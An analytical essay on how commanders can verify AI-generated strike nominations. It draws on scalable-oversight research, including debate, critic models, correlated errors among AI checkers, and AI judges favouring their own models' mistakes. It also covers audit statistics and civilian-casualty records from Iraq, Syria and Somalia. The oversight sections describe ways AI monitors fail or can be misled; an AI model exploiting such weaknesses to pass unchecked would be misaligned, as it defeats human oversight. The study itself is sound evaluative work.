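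Counting lives cannot be the only standard, though. If mistakenly striking a remote shed would kill 0.1 people on average, the first calculation would permit a strike at about a 5% probability that the shed was a military target, even though it would almost certainly be civilian. The legal duty to verify that a target is a military objective rules that out. An accuracy rate also treats every error alike, so mistaking an empty shed for a rocket store counts the same as mistaking a school for a barracks.

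Defenders of moral encroachment can point out that approvers do not usually work with probabilities. A commander reads "rocket store" in a brief and accepts it, and everyone stops looking for other explanations. If high stakes make it wrong to treat the claim as settled, they give the commander a reason to keep looking. Defenders also argue that a belief can itself wrong someone. On this view, an army wrongs a journalist if it concludes from his travel that he is a fighter, even if it never attacks him.

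Critics reply that whether there are rockets in the garage doesn't depend on who would die in a strike. If moral concern could change what it is reasonable to believe, it might also excuse wishful thinking. Rockets in the garage could also kill people in the next town, so by the same reasoning the commander would need unusually strong evidence to believe that the garage was harmless. The commander might then be justified in believing neither claim and would still have to decide whether to strike.

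The critics' approach is more practical for approvals. Keeping the probability separate from the threshold lets an army debate each openly. Merging them may tempt staff to write "95%" because the target is important. But the defenders are right that the unqualified label "rocket store" encourages people to stop checking too soon.

In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues observe that people generally adopt reliabilism about machine learning without saying so, and they distinguish epistemic from moral justification. Given that distinction, a reliable model could justify a commander in believing that rockets are probably there without justifying the strike, whichever side of the dispute about belief is right.

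### What each position would require

| Position | What the commander would need before approval | Whether the garage nomination provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardwig | Good reasons to think that people in the chain have current evidence and are free to report it honestly | For the trucks, yes; for the depot record, no |
| Goldman | A track record that the commander can verify, or agreement between experts who do not merely reflect one another | No |
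| Durán and Formanek | Evidence that the model is reliable, with reasons to trust the tests | Only if someone has tested it on recent sites in towns |
| Schmidt and Blatt | The commander's own grounds for judging it reliable, probably from a test office | No, since the brief gives only the score |
| Traditional view of stakes | A probability above the threshold for this strike | No, at 70% against a threshold of 75% or 90% |
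| Moral encroachment | Enough evidence, given who might die, to treat "rocket store" as settled | No, while "long pipes" could still mean exhausts |

None of these positions requires the commander to follow the model's calculation or learn the dialect, but none supports approving a strike on the garage based on the 0.87 alone. The most useful addition to the brief would be the model's recent record on sites in towns. That record would provide the evidence in which Hardwig's chain of reliance has to end, the track record Goldman's novice needs, and a relevant test for the reliabilist. In this case it would also count against the strike.

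## Using a second checker when the approver cannot verify

The commander knows from the model's record on sites in towns that about 30 of every 100 such nominations are wrong, but not whether the garage is one of them. Somebody has to check this nomination, and the commander cannot do most of the checking alone. An army could add a second checker, either a person or another model.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, face a similar problem. Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, the training rewards plausibility. In work on scalable oversight, researchers look for procedures that let a person, or a weaker model, supervise answers they could not judge unaided.

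In target approval, the nomination is the answer and the commander is the rater. The same procedures might help because the commander also has to judge a claim without being able to redo the work behind it. The researchers mostly worry about systems more intelligent than their supervisors, whereas the commander may lack only knowledge of a dialect, a clearance or two spare hours.

### Breaking the claim into parts

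"Active rocket store used by enemy supply unit" is too big a claim for one person to check. Decomposition splits it into questions that somebody can answer. For the garage, it might go like this:

1. An analyst or a model lists everything that must be true for the claim to hold.
2. If nobody can answer an item directly, the analyst splits it again. "The caller meant rockets" becomes "What words did he use?" and "What do mechanics in this district call exhaust pipes?"
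3. Staff send each question to someone who can answer it, without mentioning rockets.
4. The commander puts the answers together.

The dialect speaker then needs to hear only one sentence and doesn't need to know anything about satellite images. An officer who already has access to the compartment can answer one question about the recording.

Small errors add up, as they do with the inferences about the phone. Five answers that are each 95% likely to be right have only a 77% chance of all being right. Splitting the claim can also hide how the parts fit together, such as whether the trucks and the handset were there on the same nights. The list of questions may also omit the one that matters. For the Minab school, a checker would have correctly answered yes to both "Is the building still standing?" and "Does the database list a naval facility?"

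*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes having models work together to reduce a complex disagreement to a simpler point that a weaker judge can verify. In the garage case, that point might be the question about the nights.

### Having two models argue before a judge

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend opposite answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The judge has to master only the points on which the debaters still disagree, not the whole subject.

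One model would argue that the garage stores rockets and cite the trucks, the call and the handset. The other would argue that it is an ordinary garage and cite the words "long pipes" and the website that advertises exhaust fitting. In the next round, the first might answer that exhausts don't arrive under covers at midnight, and the second that the handset could have been in the bakery. The commander would then decide which points to check and choose a side.

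Experiments on debate in 2024 gave mixed results. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested judges who could see everything, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. This suggests that debate helped partly by giving judges evidence they could not see themselves, which a commander who has only a brief also needs.

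*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, read an exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief. In the debates, each side had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, some participants questioned a single adviser who argued for one answer, right or wrong. The researchers also used weaker AI models as judges.

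| Judge and procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate followed by a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but Gemma's could not. An army that replaced the human judge with a model to save time might therefore make worse decisions.

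A target brief is more like the experiment's single adviser than its debate, because staff who want a target approved argue one side. Hearing one side did not help people in the experiment. Hearing both sides did, but they were still right only 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A debate could show the commander what to check next, but its verdict alone would be weak grounds for approving a strike.

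### Having a separate model look for errors

A critic model reviews a finished answer and reports whether it is right and, if not, where the error is, without having to defend a side. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge received input only from the proposer.

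In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models tested, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions. In those three, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones. The critic made no difference in the other two.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Without a critic, one of the judges that did not benefit had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that researchers reviewed. With a critic, that fell to 16–31%, and the judge had started to summarise the critic's assessment instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. People may well also rely on a critic instead of checking for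 themselves. In the CSIRO experiment, those who read a model's explanations missed most of the errors.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. On the programming problems, a second model arguing for its own solution did not match the critic either. An army could therefore use a short procedure:

1. The targeteer gives the critic the nomination and its source files.
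2. The critic looks for the most serious error and names the file that shows it.
3. The commander, or someone with the right access, opens that file before deciding.

In the garage case, a useful objection would be that the 5 March summary uses the phrase "long pipes" and the word "rockets" first appears on 6 March. The commander can confirm this in a minute. An objection like "The signals evidence appears weak" would only give the commander another opinion to trust. Earlier research found that critics also invent problems, which is another reason to open the file.

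### When the gap in ability grows

A checker that works today may fail when the model it checks improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 10 games in 11. They estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the supervised system was 400 points above its overseer in general ability, and less often when it was stronger still.

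More capable judges did better in most of the debate tests, though on one set of questions they did hardly any better. On another set, more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. If these patterns carry over to targeting, an army would gain more from a judge who knows the dialect or the district than from more eloquent models. The 51.7% figure does not carry over, because all the judges were models and nobody has an Elo rating for a commander reading a target brief.

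### Why the second checker must make different mistakes

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of wrong nominations, and an objection from either one stops the strike. If their errors are independent, both miss the same wrong nomination 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both miss it 10% of the time and the second checker adds nothing. For cases in between, where m is the share each checker misses and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

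both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for leading models from three companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model judged which of two chatbot answers was better, and each was right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If it were the same for target checkers:

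both miss = 0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09 ≈ 6%

| How the two checkers' errors are related | Wrong nominations both miss | Out of 30 wrong nominations |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0.3 |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 6% | 1.8 |
| Identical | 10% | 3 |

An army that assumed independence would expect about one wrong nomination to get through in every three lists of this size, but with the measured correlation the expected number would be more than five.

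Two studies from 2025 found that shared errors are common and that better models share more of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models shared errors even when their developers and designs differed.

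*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models, and also found that AI judges favour models that make mistakes like their own. In one case, a judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

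Using the same model to produce an answer and check it is riskier still. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models'.

Adding checkers helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Together, the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of these items were ambiguous even to people, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the overlap. If nine models approved the garage, their agreement might be worth little more than two independent approvals.

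A weaker checker can be more useful than a strong one if it makes different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open models, though the small models were wrong about a third of the time. If one checker misses 10% of errors and the other misses a third, both would miss about 4%, compared with 6% for two strong but similar checkers. But the weaker checker might also object to a third of the sound nominations, so somebody would have to review more than 300 false alarms for every 1,000.

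Checkers should also give their verdicts separately. When Carro and colleagues had seven copies of one model discuss a question, outnumbered copies with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered copies with the wrong answer corrected it 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, outnumbered members gave up right answers 11% of the time and corrected wrong ones 28% of the time.

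An army can measure how many errors a second checker would catch only by testing it on the first model's real mistakes. According to *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones the first model tends to make. A supplier who tests the checker on obvious planted mistakes, such as a tank labelled as a building, will overestimate how many errors it would catch in use.

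### Images are a shared weakness

Much of the garage nomination depends on pictures, which leading models still misread in similar ways. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. The best five were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. Of all the models' wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than with text. Asking a model to think longer about a picture of a truck is therefore unlikely to correct a misreading.

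*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two others. The best model was right 53.6% of the time, compared with 93.1% for people. When five or more models failed a question, typically about 80% of them failed for the same reason. In *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), none of eight models solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions, even with three attempts at each.

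These figures overstate how often models misread ordinary pictures, because the designers of two of the tests looked for questions that models get wrong. The figures are better evidence that different models fail on the same questions, which people answer correctly. For the satellite images of the garage, a person who has not heard about the rockets is probably a better second checker than another vision model. People also miss things, especially when tired, but they should be less likely to miss what the first model missed.

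### What is different about a target

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers, so researchers could run a program or look up a fact to check whether the critic was better than the judge. An army may never learn what was in the garage, so it may not know whether its critic meets the condition that Elasky and colleagues identified. Audits that use cases with known answers can provide some of the missing evidence.

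The judges also usually had more information than the commander would. In the critic experiments, they saw the whole problem and the whole solution. In the 2024 experiments, where the text was hidden from the judges, the debaters could quote from it. A critic that finds the word "rockets" missing from a restricted transcript may not be allowed to show the commander the line that proves it. The commander would then have to take the critic's word, as the judges did in the pairings where critics did not help. A cleared proxy would have to judge that point instead.

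None of the experiments included an enemy who tampered with the evidence. If the enemy parks empty covered trucks at a garage to draw attention away from the real store, both debaters will argue honestly from the same misleading evidence. Debate can expose a bad argument about the trucks, but it can't expose a deception that neither model has noticed. The models' agreement would then add no corroboration, as with dependent intelligence sources.

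A mistaken strike also cannot be undone, whereas a developer can discard a bad rating and retrain the model. This is a reason to let any credible objection stop a nomination, instead of counting votes. But if two independent checkers each wrongly object to 10% of sound nominations, together they will stop 19% (1 − 0.90²), or about 184 of 970. These mistaken objections mostly waste staff time, unless the target is about to attack.

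### Checking fixed sites against public records

The comparison with the experiments is strongest for errors like the one that killed the children in Minab. A critic model could search maps, websites, business listings and commercial satellite images for anything that contradicts the official description of a fixed target. Maven's new functions may already do some of this.

The judge here is the commander, who can be well informed because he or she can open a school's website without a clearance or special skill. The army can also build a test with known answers by choosing several hundred sites whose current use is public knowledge, including some whose use has changed.

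Shared errors also matter less, because there is little reason to expect a model reading a school's website to repeat a mistake in an old database entry. Even a second copy of the first model could catch such an error if it worked from different evidence. Websites and listings are also mostly text, which leading models handle more reliably than pictures.

A website for a fake school could still mislead the critic, but years of matching satellite images would be much harder to fake. If the deception worked, the army would spare a military target, which is a less serious mistake than bombing a real school.

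Checking the critic's objections would take little time. Suppose 30 of 1,000 fixed targets are outdated, and public sources contradict the official description of 20 of them. If the critic finds 80% of those contradictions and wrongly objects to 5% of the 970 up-to-date targets, it would produce 16 correct objections and about 49 wrong ones. At five minutes each, one person could check all 65 in about five and a half hours.

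The critic would not object to the other 14 outdated targets. Ten of them would have left no public trace that contradicted the database, so running the critic again on the same sources would not find them. That would take a new picture or somebody who knows the place.

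## Finding out afterwards whether approvals were right

Extra checkers are worth their cost only if they stop wrong nominations. The easiest figures to collect are the numbers of nominations that reviewers approve and reject, but these say little about whether the reviewers stopped the right ones. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 nominations, of which 30 are wrong, and each office rejects 50:

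| | Careful office | Office that rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations rejected | 27 | 1 or 2 |
| Sound nominations rejected | 23 | 48 or 49 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 3 | 28 or 29 |

Both offices approve 950 of 1,000 nominations and reject 5%. A change in the rejection rate is just as hard to interpret. If it falls from 5% to 2%, the targeteers may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking the nominations.

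An army needs to know what share of wrong nominations its reviewers reject, and what share of sound ones they reject. It needs both figures because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. To calculate either, the army has to know which nominations were wrong. It can create wrong nominations itself, or find out later what was at the places it attacked.

### Planting errors in exercises

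Airports do something similar to test baggage screeners. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screeners notice. For targeting, staff could take sound nominations for sites they know well, change one fact in each, and mix them with unaltered ones. Suppose an exercise contains 500 nominations, of which 50 have a planted error, ten of each kind:

| Planted error | Caught, out of 10 |
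|---|---|
| Coordinates of the building next door | 10 |
| "Rockets" in the brief, "long pipes" in the transcript | 9 |
| A phone whose owner has sold it | 7 |
| Two reports from one informant, presented as independent | 6 |
| A building that has changed use since its database entry | 4 |

The reviewers caught 36 of 50, or 72%, with a plausible range of 58–83%. The separate rows are less precise, since four out of ten could mean a true rate anywhere from 17% to 69%. They are still useful for deciding where to look first, and the row with the lowest catch rate covers the kind of error that led to the Minab strike.

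The result can also help estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose the same reviewers find 18 genuine errors among 1,000 live nominations. If they catch 72% of real errors, as they did with the planted ones, there were about 25 real errors (18 ÷ 0.72), and seven got through. But if most real errors are changed buildings, of which reviewers catch only 40%, there were about 45, and 27 got through. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble the real ones, and testers cannot plant kinds of error they have not thought of.

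Reviewers will probably do better in an exercise than at work. They know that someone is testing them, and one nomination in ten in the exercise is wrong, so they find errors often enough to stay alert. The exercise would need about 1,670 nominations to include 50 errors at a more realistic rate of 3%. It should also give reviewers only as much time as they get in a war, since their accuracy in two-hour checks is weak evidence of their accuracy in six-minute ones.

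The army should run these tests on a copy of the system with no connection to weapons. If a reviewer missed a planted error in the live queue, a crew might bomb the wrong building.

### How little a clean audit proves

An army can also audit real approvals by choosing some at random and re-verifying them fully. Suppose auditors check 100 approved nominations and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be:

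chance of no errors = (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

At an error rate of 1%, that chance is 37%, so a clean audit would be unremarkable. At 3% it is just under 5%. The audit therefore rules out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but 30 of every 1,000 nominations could still be wrong. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly three divided by the number checked:

| Nominations audited, with no errors found | Errors still possible in every 1,000 | Work at two hours each |
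|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 200 hours |
| 300 | 10 | 600 hours |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2,000 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 | 6,000 hours |

These limits assume that the auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, the error rate could still be as high as about 6% after an audit of 100 approvals finds no errors. If they compare a database entry with the same old picture that the reviewers used, they will recognise hardly any outdated sites, and a larger sample won't help.

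### What a log has to keep

When an audit or a strike reveals a mistake, investigators have to reconstruct what the approver knew at the time. For the garage, they would need at least these records:

| What the log keeps | What investigators could establish |
|---|---|
| The exact page on the screen, with its version | Whether the approver read "rockets" or "long pipes" |
| When the approver opened and closed each file | Whether the approver ever opened the transcript |
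| Warnings, and who dismissed them | Whether anyone saw that the depot record was eleven years old |
| Questions and answers | Whether the commander asked about the bakery |
| Evidence withheld from the approver | Whether the recording was off limits |
| Software versions, and what each produced | Which other nominations used the same faulty model |
| The original video, images and recordings | Whether anyone was visible in the yard |
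| The decision, the reason for it and the time of the strike | Whether anything changed between approval and attack |

Reading times alone can't establish whether an officer checked the evidence. If the log shows that an officer opened the brief at 14:02 and approved it 21 seconds later, the officer cannot have checked the evidence in that session, but may have spent an hour on the folder that morning. A long session is even weaker evidence, since a file can stay open while the officer is away.

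American records have often fallen well short of this. Congress required an independent study of how the Pentagon handles civilian casualties, which the research institute RAND published as *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022). It found that staff typed some strikes into the log by hand. It also found that when a new system replaced the tool that stored strike video in the war against the Islamic State (ISIS), one official had to fly to another country to collect a copy of the database. After one intense series of strikes in Iraq, ten people had to piece together three days of events to establish whether a coalition bomb had hit a particular building. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) adds that commands kept their data on separate spreadsheets.

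The logs may not show whether AI was involved in a strike. In February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that machine learning had helped to identify the targets. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted responsibility for his death. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a military spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. If someone later found a fault in the software, the military might be unable to list the strikes it had affected.

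### The three stages of battle damage assessment

After a strike, analysts carry out a battle damage assessment. Cohen described its three stages for CNN in July 2026. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

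A strike on the wrong place can pass the basic checks. A bomb that destroys the garage has hit and damaged its intended target, even if the garage held only exhaust pipes. Since 2019, commanders have also had to order an assessment of collateral damage, which McNerney and colleagues define as damage outside the target's boundary. People inside a wrongly identified building are within that boundary, so this check might not count them. The third stage is the most likely to reveal that the target was a mistake.

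For the Minab school, analysts finished the first two stages within a week, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible. According to Cohen's three anonymous sources, nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, although it almost always follows a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the Pentagon's separate investigation was meant to replace it, because the case needed someone independent of every agency involved in the strike. That is a reasonable concern, since the DIA oversees the database that listed the school as a naval facility. But one of the sources said both reviews could have gone ahead at the same time, and the investigators could have used the DIA's findings as evidence.

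The same source suggested another motive, saying that senior leaders at the Pentagon and Central Command did not want a repeat of the previous year. A third-stage assessment had then contradicted President Trump by finding that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The White House was angry, and the DIA's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Whether or not that explains the decision on Minab, a review that commanders can decline to order is least dependable when its result would embarrass them.

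### Looking again with the same camera

Drone video often provides much of the evidence both before and after a strike. If a roof hid a family from the drone before the strike, it will probably hide their bodies after it collapses. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of 21 cases in Afghanistan in 2010 in which investigators on the ground found civilian casualties. Assessments based on aerial video had missed them in 19 of the 21.

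Suppose one strike in five kills civilians, and video misses the deaths 90% of the time. After a review that finds no casualties:

chance of civilian deaths = (0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 18%

The clean review lowers the chance only from 20% to 18%. The 90% figure comes from few cases and may be too high for strikes in open country, where bodies are easier to see. A 2018 review by the Pentagon's Joint Staff found that military sources had helped identify 168 of 191 acknowledged incidents in the war against ISIS. Yet reports from outside the military accounted for 58% of all the casualties it identified from 2015 to 2017. McNerney and colleagues explain that the military is good at noticing small incidents in the open or in vehicles, but worse at noticing strikes on buildings, which tend to kill more people.

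Reviewers can also repeat the assumptions behind an approval. In September 2015 coalition aircraft bombed two neighbouring houses in Mosul, Iraq, which intelligence had identified as an ISIS headquarters. They killed Mayada Razzo, her daughter Tuqa, her brother-in-law Mohannad and his son Najib. Mayada's husband, Basim, survived. Khan and Gopal (2017) obtained part of the military's investigation for *The Uncounted*. A drone had filmed the property for a total of 95 minutes over three days. Its operators saw no weapons, but the investigators' report noted that ISIS did not openly display them. The operators saw men opening a gate, which they judged consistent with a headquarters. They saw no women or children outdoors, but most of the filming was in the afternoon heat, and women rarely went out under ISIS.

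Almost any quiet household would have passed this test for a headquarters. The coalition then posted video of the strike online, describing it as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. The video accurately showed two buildings collapsing, but it added nothing about who lived there, which became known through Basim Razzo and his relatives. The investigation later concluded that the targeting process "remains sound". It also reported that the drone footage no longer existed because of an equipment error, so nobody could check how the operators had interpreted it.

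### A survey on the ground in Iraq

Khan and Gopal also tried to measure how often air strikes killed civilians. They visited every air strike site they could identify in the town centres of Shura and Qaiyara and in the Aden district of eastern Mosul, three parts of northern Iraq that ISIS had held. The 103 strikes they found included ones that had hit ISIS and harmed nobody else. They interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, compared satellite images from before and after, and verified each reported death with local officials, health workers or security forces.

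About one strike in five had killed civilians. The coalition's own figures for Iraq were 89 out of more than 14,000 strikes, or about one in 157, so the rate on the ground was 31 times as high. Some of the 103 strikes may have been the Iraqi air force's, so Khan and Gopal asked American analysts to compare the sites with the coalition's log:

| Strikes included | Number | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed, at least |
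|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 | 21 |
| Within 600 metres | 65 | 15 | 54 |
| All sites | 103 | About one in five | 75 |

Even in the strictest group, the rate is 20%. That group has only 30 strikes, so the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 37%, but the low end of that range is about 15 times the official figure.

The figure of 31 can't be applied to the whole war because the survey covered towns and a dense city district, while the official rate covered all of Iraq, including strikes on isolated positions with few civilians nearby. That difference could explain some of the gap. In Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), Khan and Gopal gave reasons to think their figure was, if anything, too low. They left out western Mosul, where the bombing was heavier, and the coalition had unusually good informants in the areas they chose. Whether or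 not the sample represents the whole war, the coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths in it, including the 21 closest to its own logged strikes.

Civilian deaths are also an imperfect measure of wrong approvals, because a strike on a real rocket store can kill a passer-by and a strike on a harmless garage can kill nobody. Khan and Gopal's findings on targets come closer to measuring the approvals. They found that ISIS appeared to have been nearby in about a third of the deadly strikes. They could find no ISIS target in about half of the deadly strikes, or roughly one in ten of all the strikes they examined. That figure may include some sites where fighters had been present but left no trace, and it leaves out strikes on the wrong building that killed nobody.

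### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's analysis of what happened after US forces introduced Project Maven's image-recognition software in Somalia in December 2017. It uses Airwars' records of strikes that local and other sources attributed to the United States, and compares the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures:

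| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from there being more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from more deaths per strike on average. The share of strikes that were harmful rose from roughly nine of 64 to 31 of 153, a change small enough to be chance.

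Maven's purpose was to find more targets faster, so it could have contributed to the extra strikes, but the rules for strikes also changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump had designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted restrictions. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Even without new software, these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

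Comparing only the nine months between the rule change and Maven's arrival with the period afterwards would remove part of this problem but leave fewer strikes to compare. It would be better to compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. If its logs are like those for the strike that killed al-Rawi, it may not know. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence of AI reducing harm, is sound, but these figures can't show that AI increased harm. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology helps protect civilians.

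The number of strikes is also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that because several forces bomb Somalia, a broad count may attribute other countries' strikes to the United States, while a narrow count may miss covert American strikes.

Official figures are no safer to rely on. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely American action there has killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five deaths. After a strike in April 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians. The unit that carried out the strike later found in its own investigation that it had killed a woman and a child, according to the Mail & Guardian. DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that the command stopped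 publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. A similar comparison for recent years would therefore rely almost entirely on outside counts.

### The car at Barisha

A single case can show more directly what software contributed, if the records survive. During the 2019 raid at Barisha, in Syria, Maven reportedly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. Most US surveillance was trained on the ISIS leader's compound at the time. The attack that followed hit a car about 300 metres away, wounding Barakat and killing his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. According to Shabibi, the three had spent the day working at an olive press.

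The military rejected Barakat's claim. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. The possible mistake was deciding that the people in it were a threat. A test of Maven's accuracy would count the detection as a success, and a review of the aerial video might confirm only that a car had been approaching. To judge the approval, investigators would need to know what the commander saw besides the detection, how much time there was to decide, and whether anything indicated who was inside. They would also need evidence from the ground, such as whether the olive press had employed the three men.

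### The military's case against outside counts

Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition against ISIS, set out the objections to outside counts in 2017. In Townsend's *Response to Samuel Oakford on ForeignPolicy.com*, he argued that critics relied on scant information from questionable sources and could not make the detailed assessments that the coalition could. He wrote that the coalition had assessed 270 allegations from Airwars and found 258 not credible:

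| Reason | Allegations |
|---|---|
| No coalition strike near the place | 119 |
| Date or location too vague to assess | 60 |
| Too little evidence, or assessment still under way | 79 |

Some of this criticism is fair. Witnesses on the ground often cannot tell whose aircraft dropped a bomb, and outsiders cannot see the coalition's video or intercepted signals. A dead fighter without a uniform may also look like a civilian. But Townsend's last group includes cases that the coalition had not finished assessing, so not all 258 had been rejected.

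The largest group depends on the strike log. An Air Force officer told Khan and Gopal that the coalition had "100 percent accountability" for where its weapons landed. But analysts said the coalition was unlikely to have hit Qaiyara's water plant because the nearest logged strike was 600 metres away. Khan and Gopal then found the coalition's video of a direct hit on the plant. A spokesman explained a similar mismatch at the town's bridge by saying that the log included only one of several strikes within an hour. A missing entry in an incomplete log is weak evidence that no strike took place.

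The military's "more likely than not" standard also lowers the official count. Suppose 100 separate reports each have a 40% chance of being true. About 40 are probably true, but the official count would include none of them. McNerney and colleagues found that in practice the military often applies an even higher standard, and they recommend publishing a range of estimates instead of a single count.

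Outside and official counts can come close when the military investigates the same incident. In August 2026 the Pentagon accepted that it had killed civilians in three strikes in Yemen the year before, all of which Airwars had referred to it. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the Pentagon accepted 80 deaths at the port of Ras Isa, where Airwars had counted at least 84. It accepted five deaths at a house in Sanaa, more than the three or four Airwars had first reported. It also accepted 68 at a detention centre, which brought the official total for the campaign to 153. Airwars counted at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents, so most of the disagreement is about incidents for which the Pentagon has accepted no deaths.
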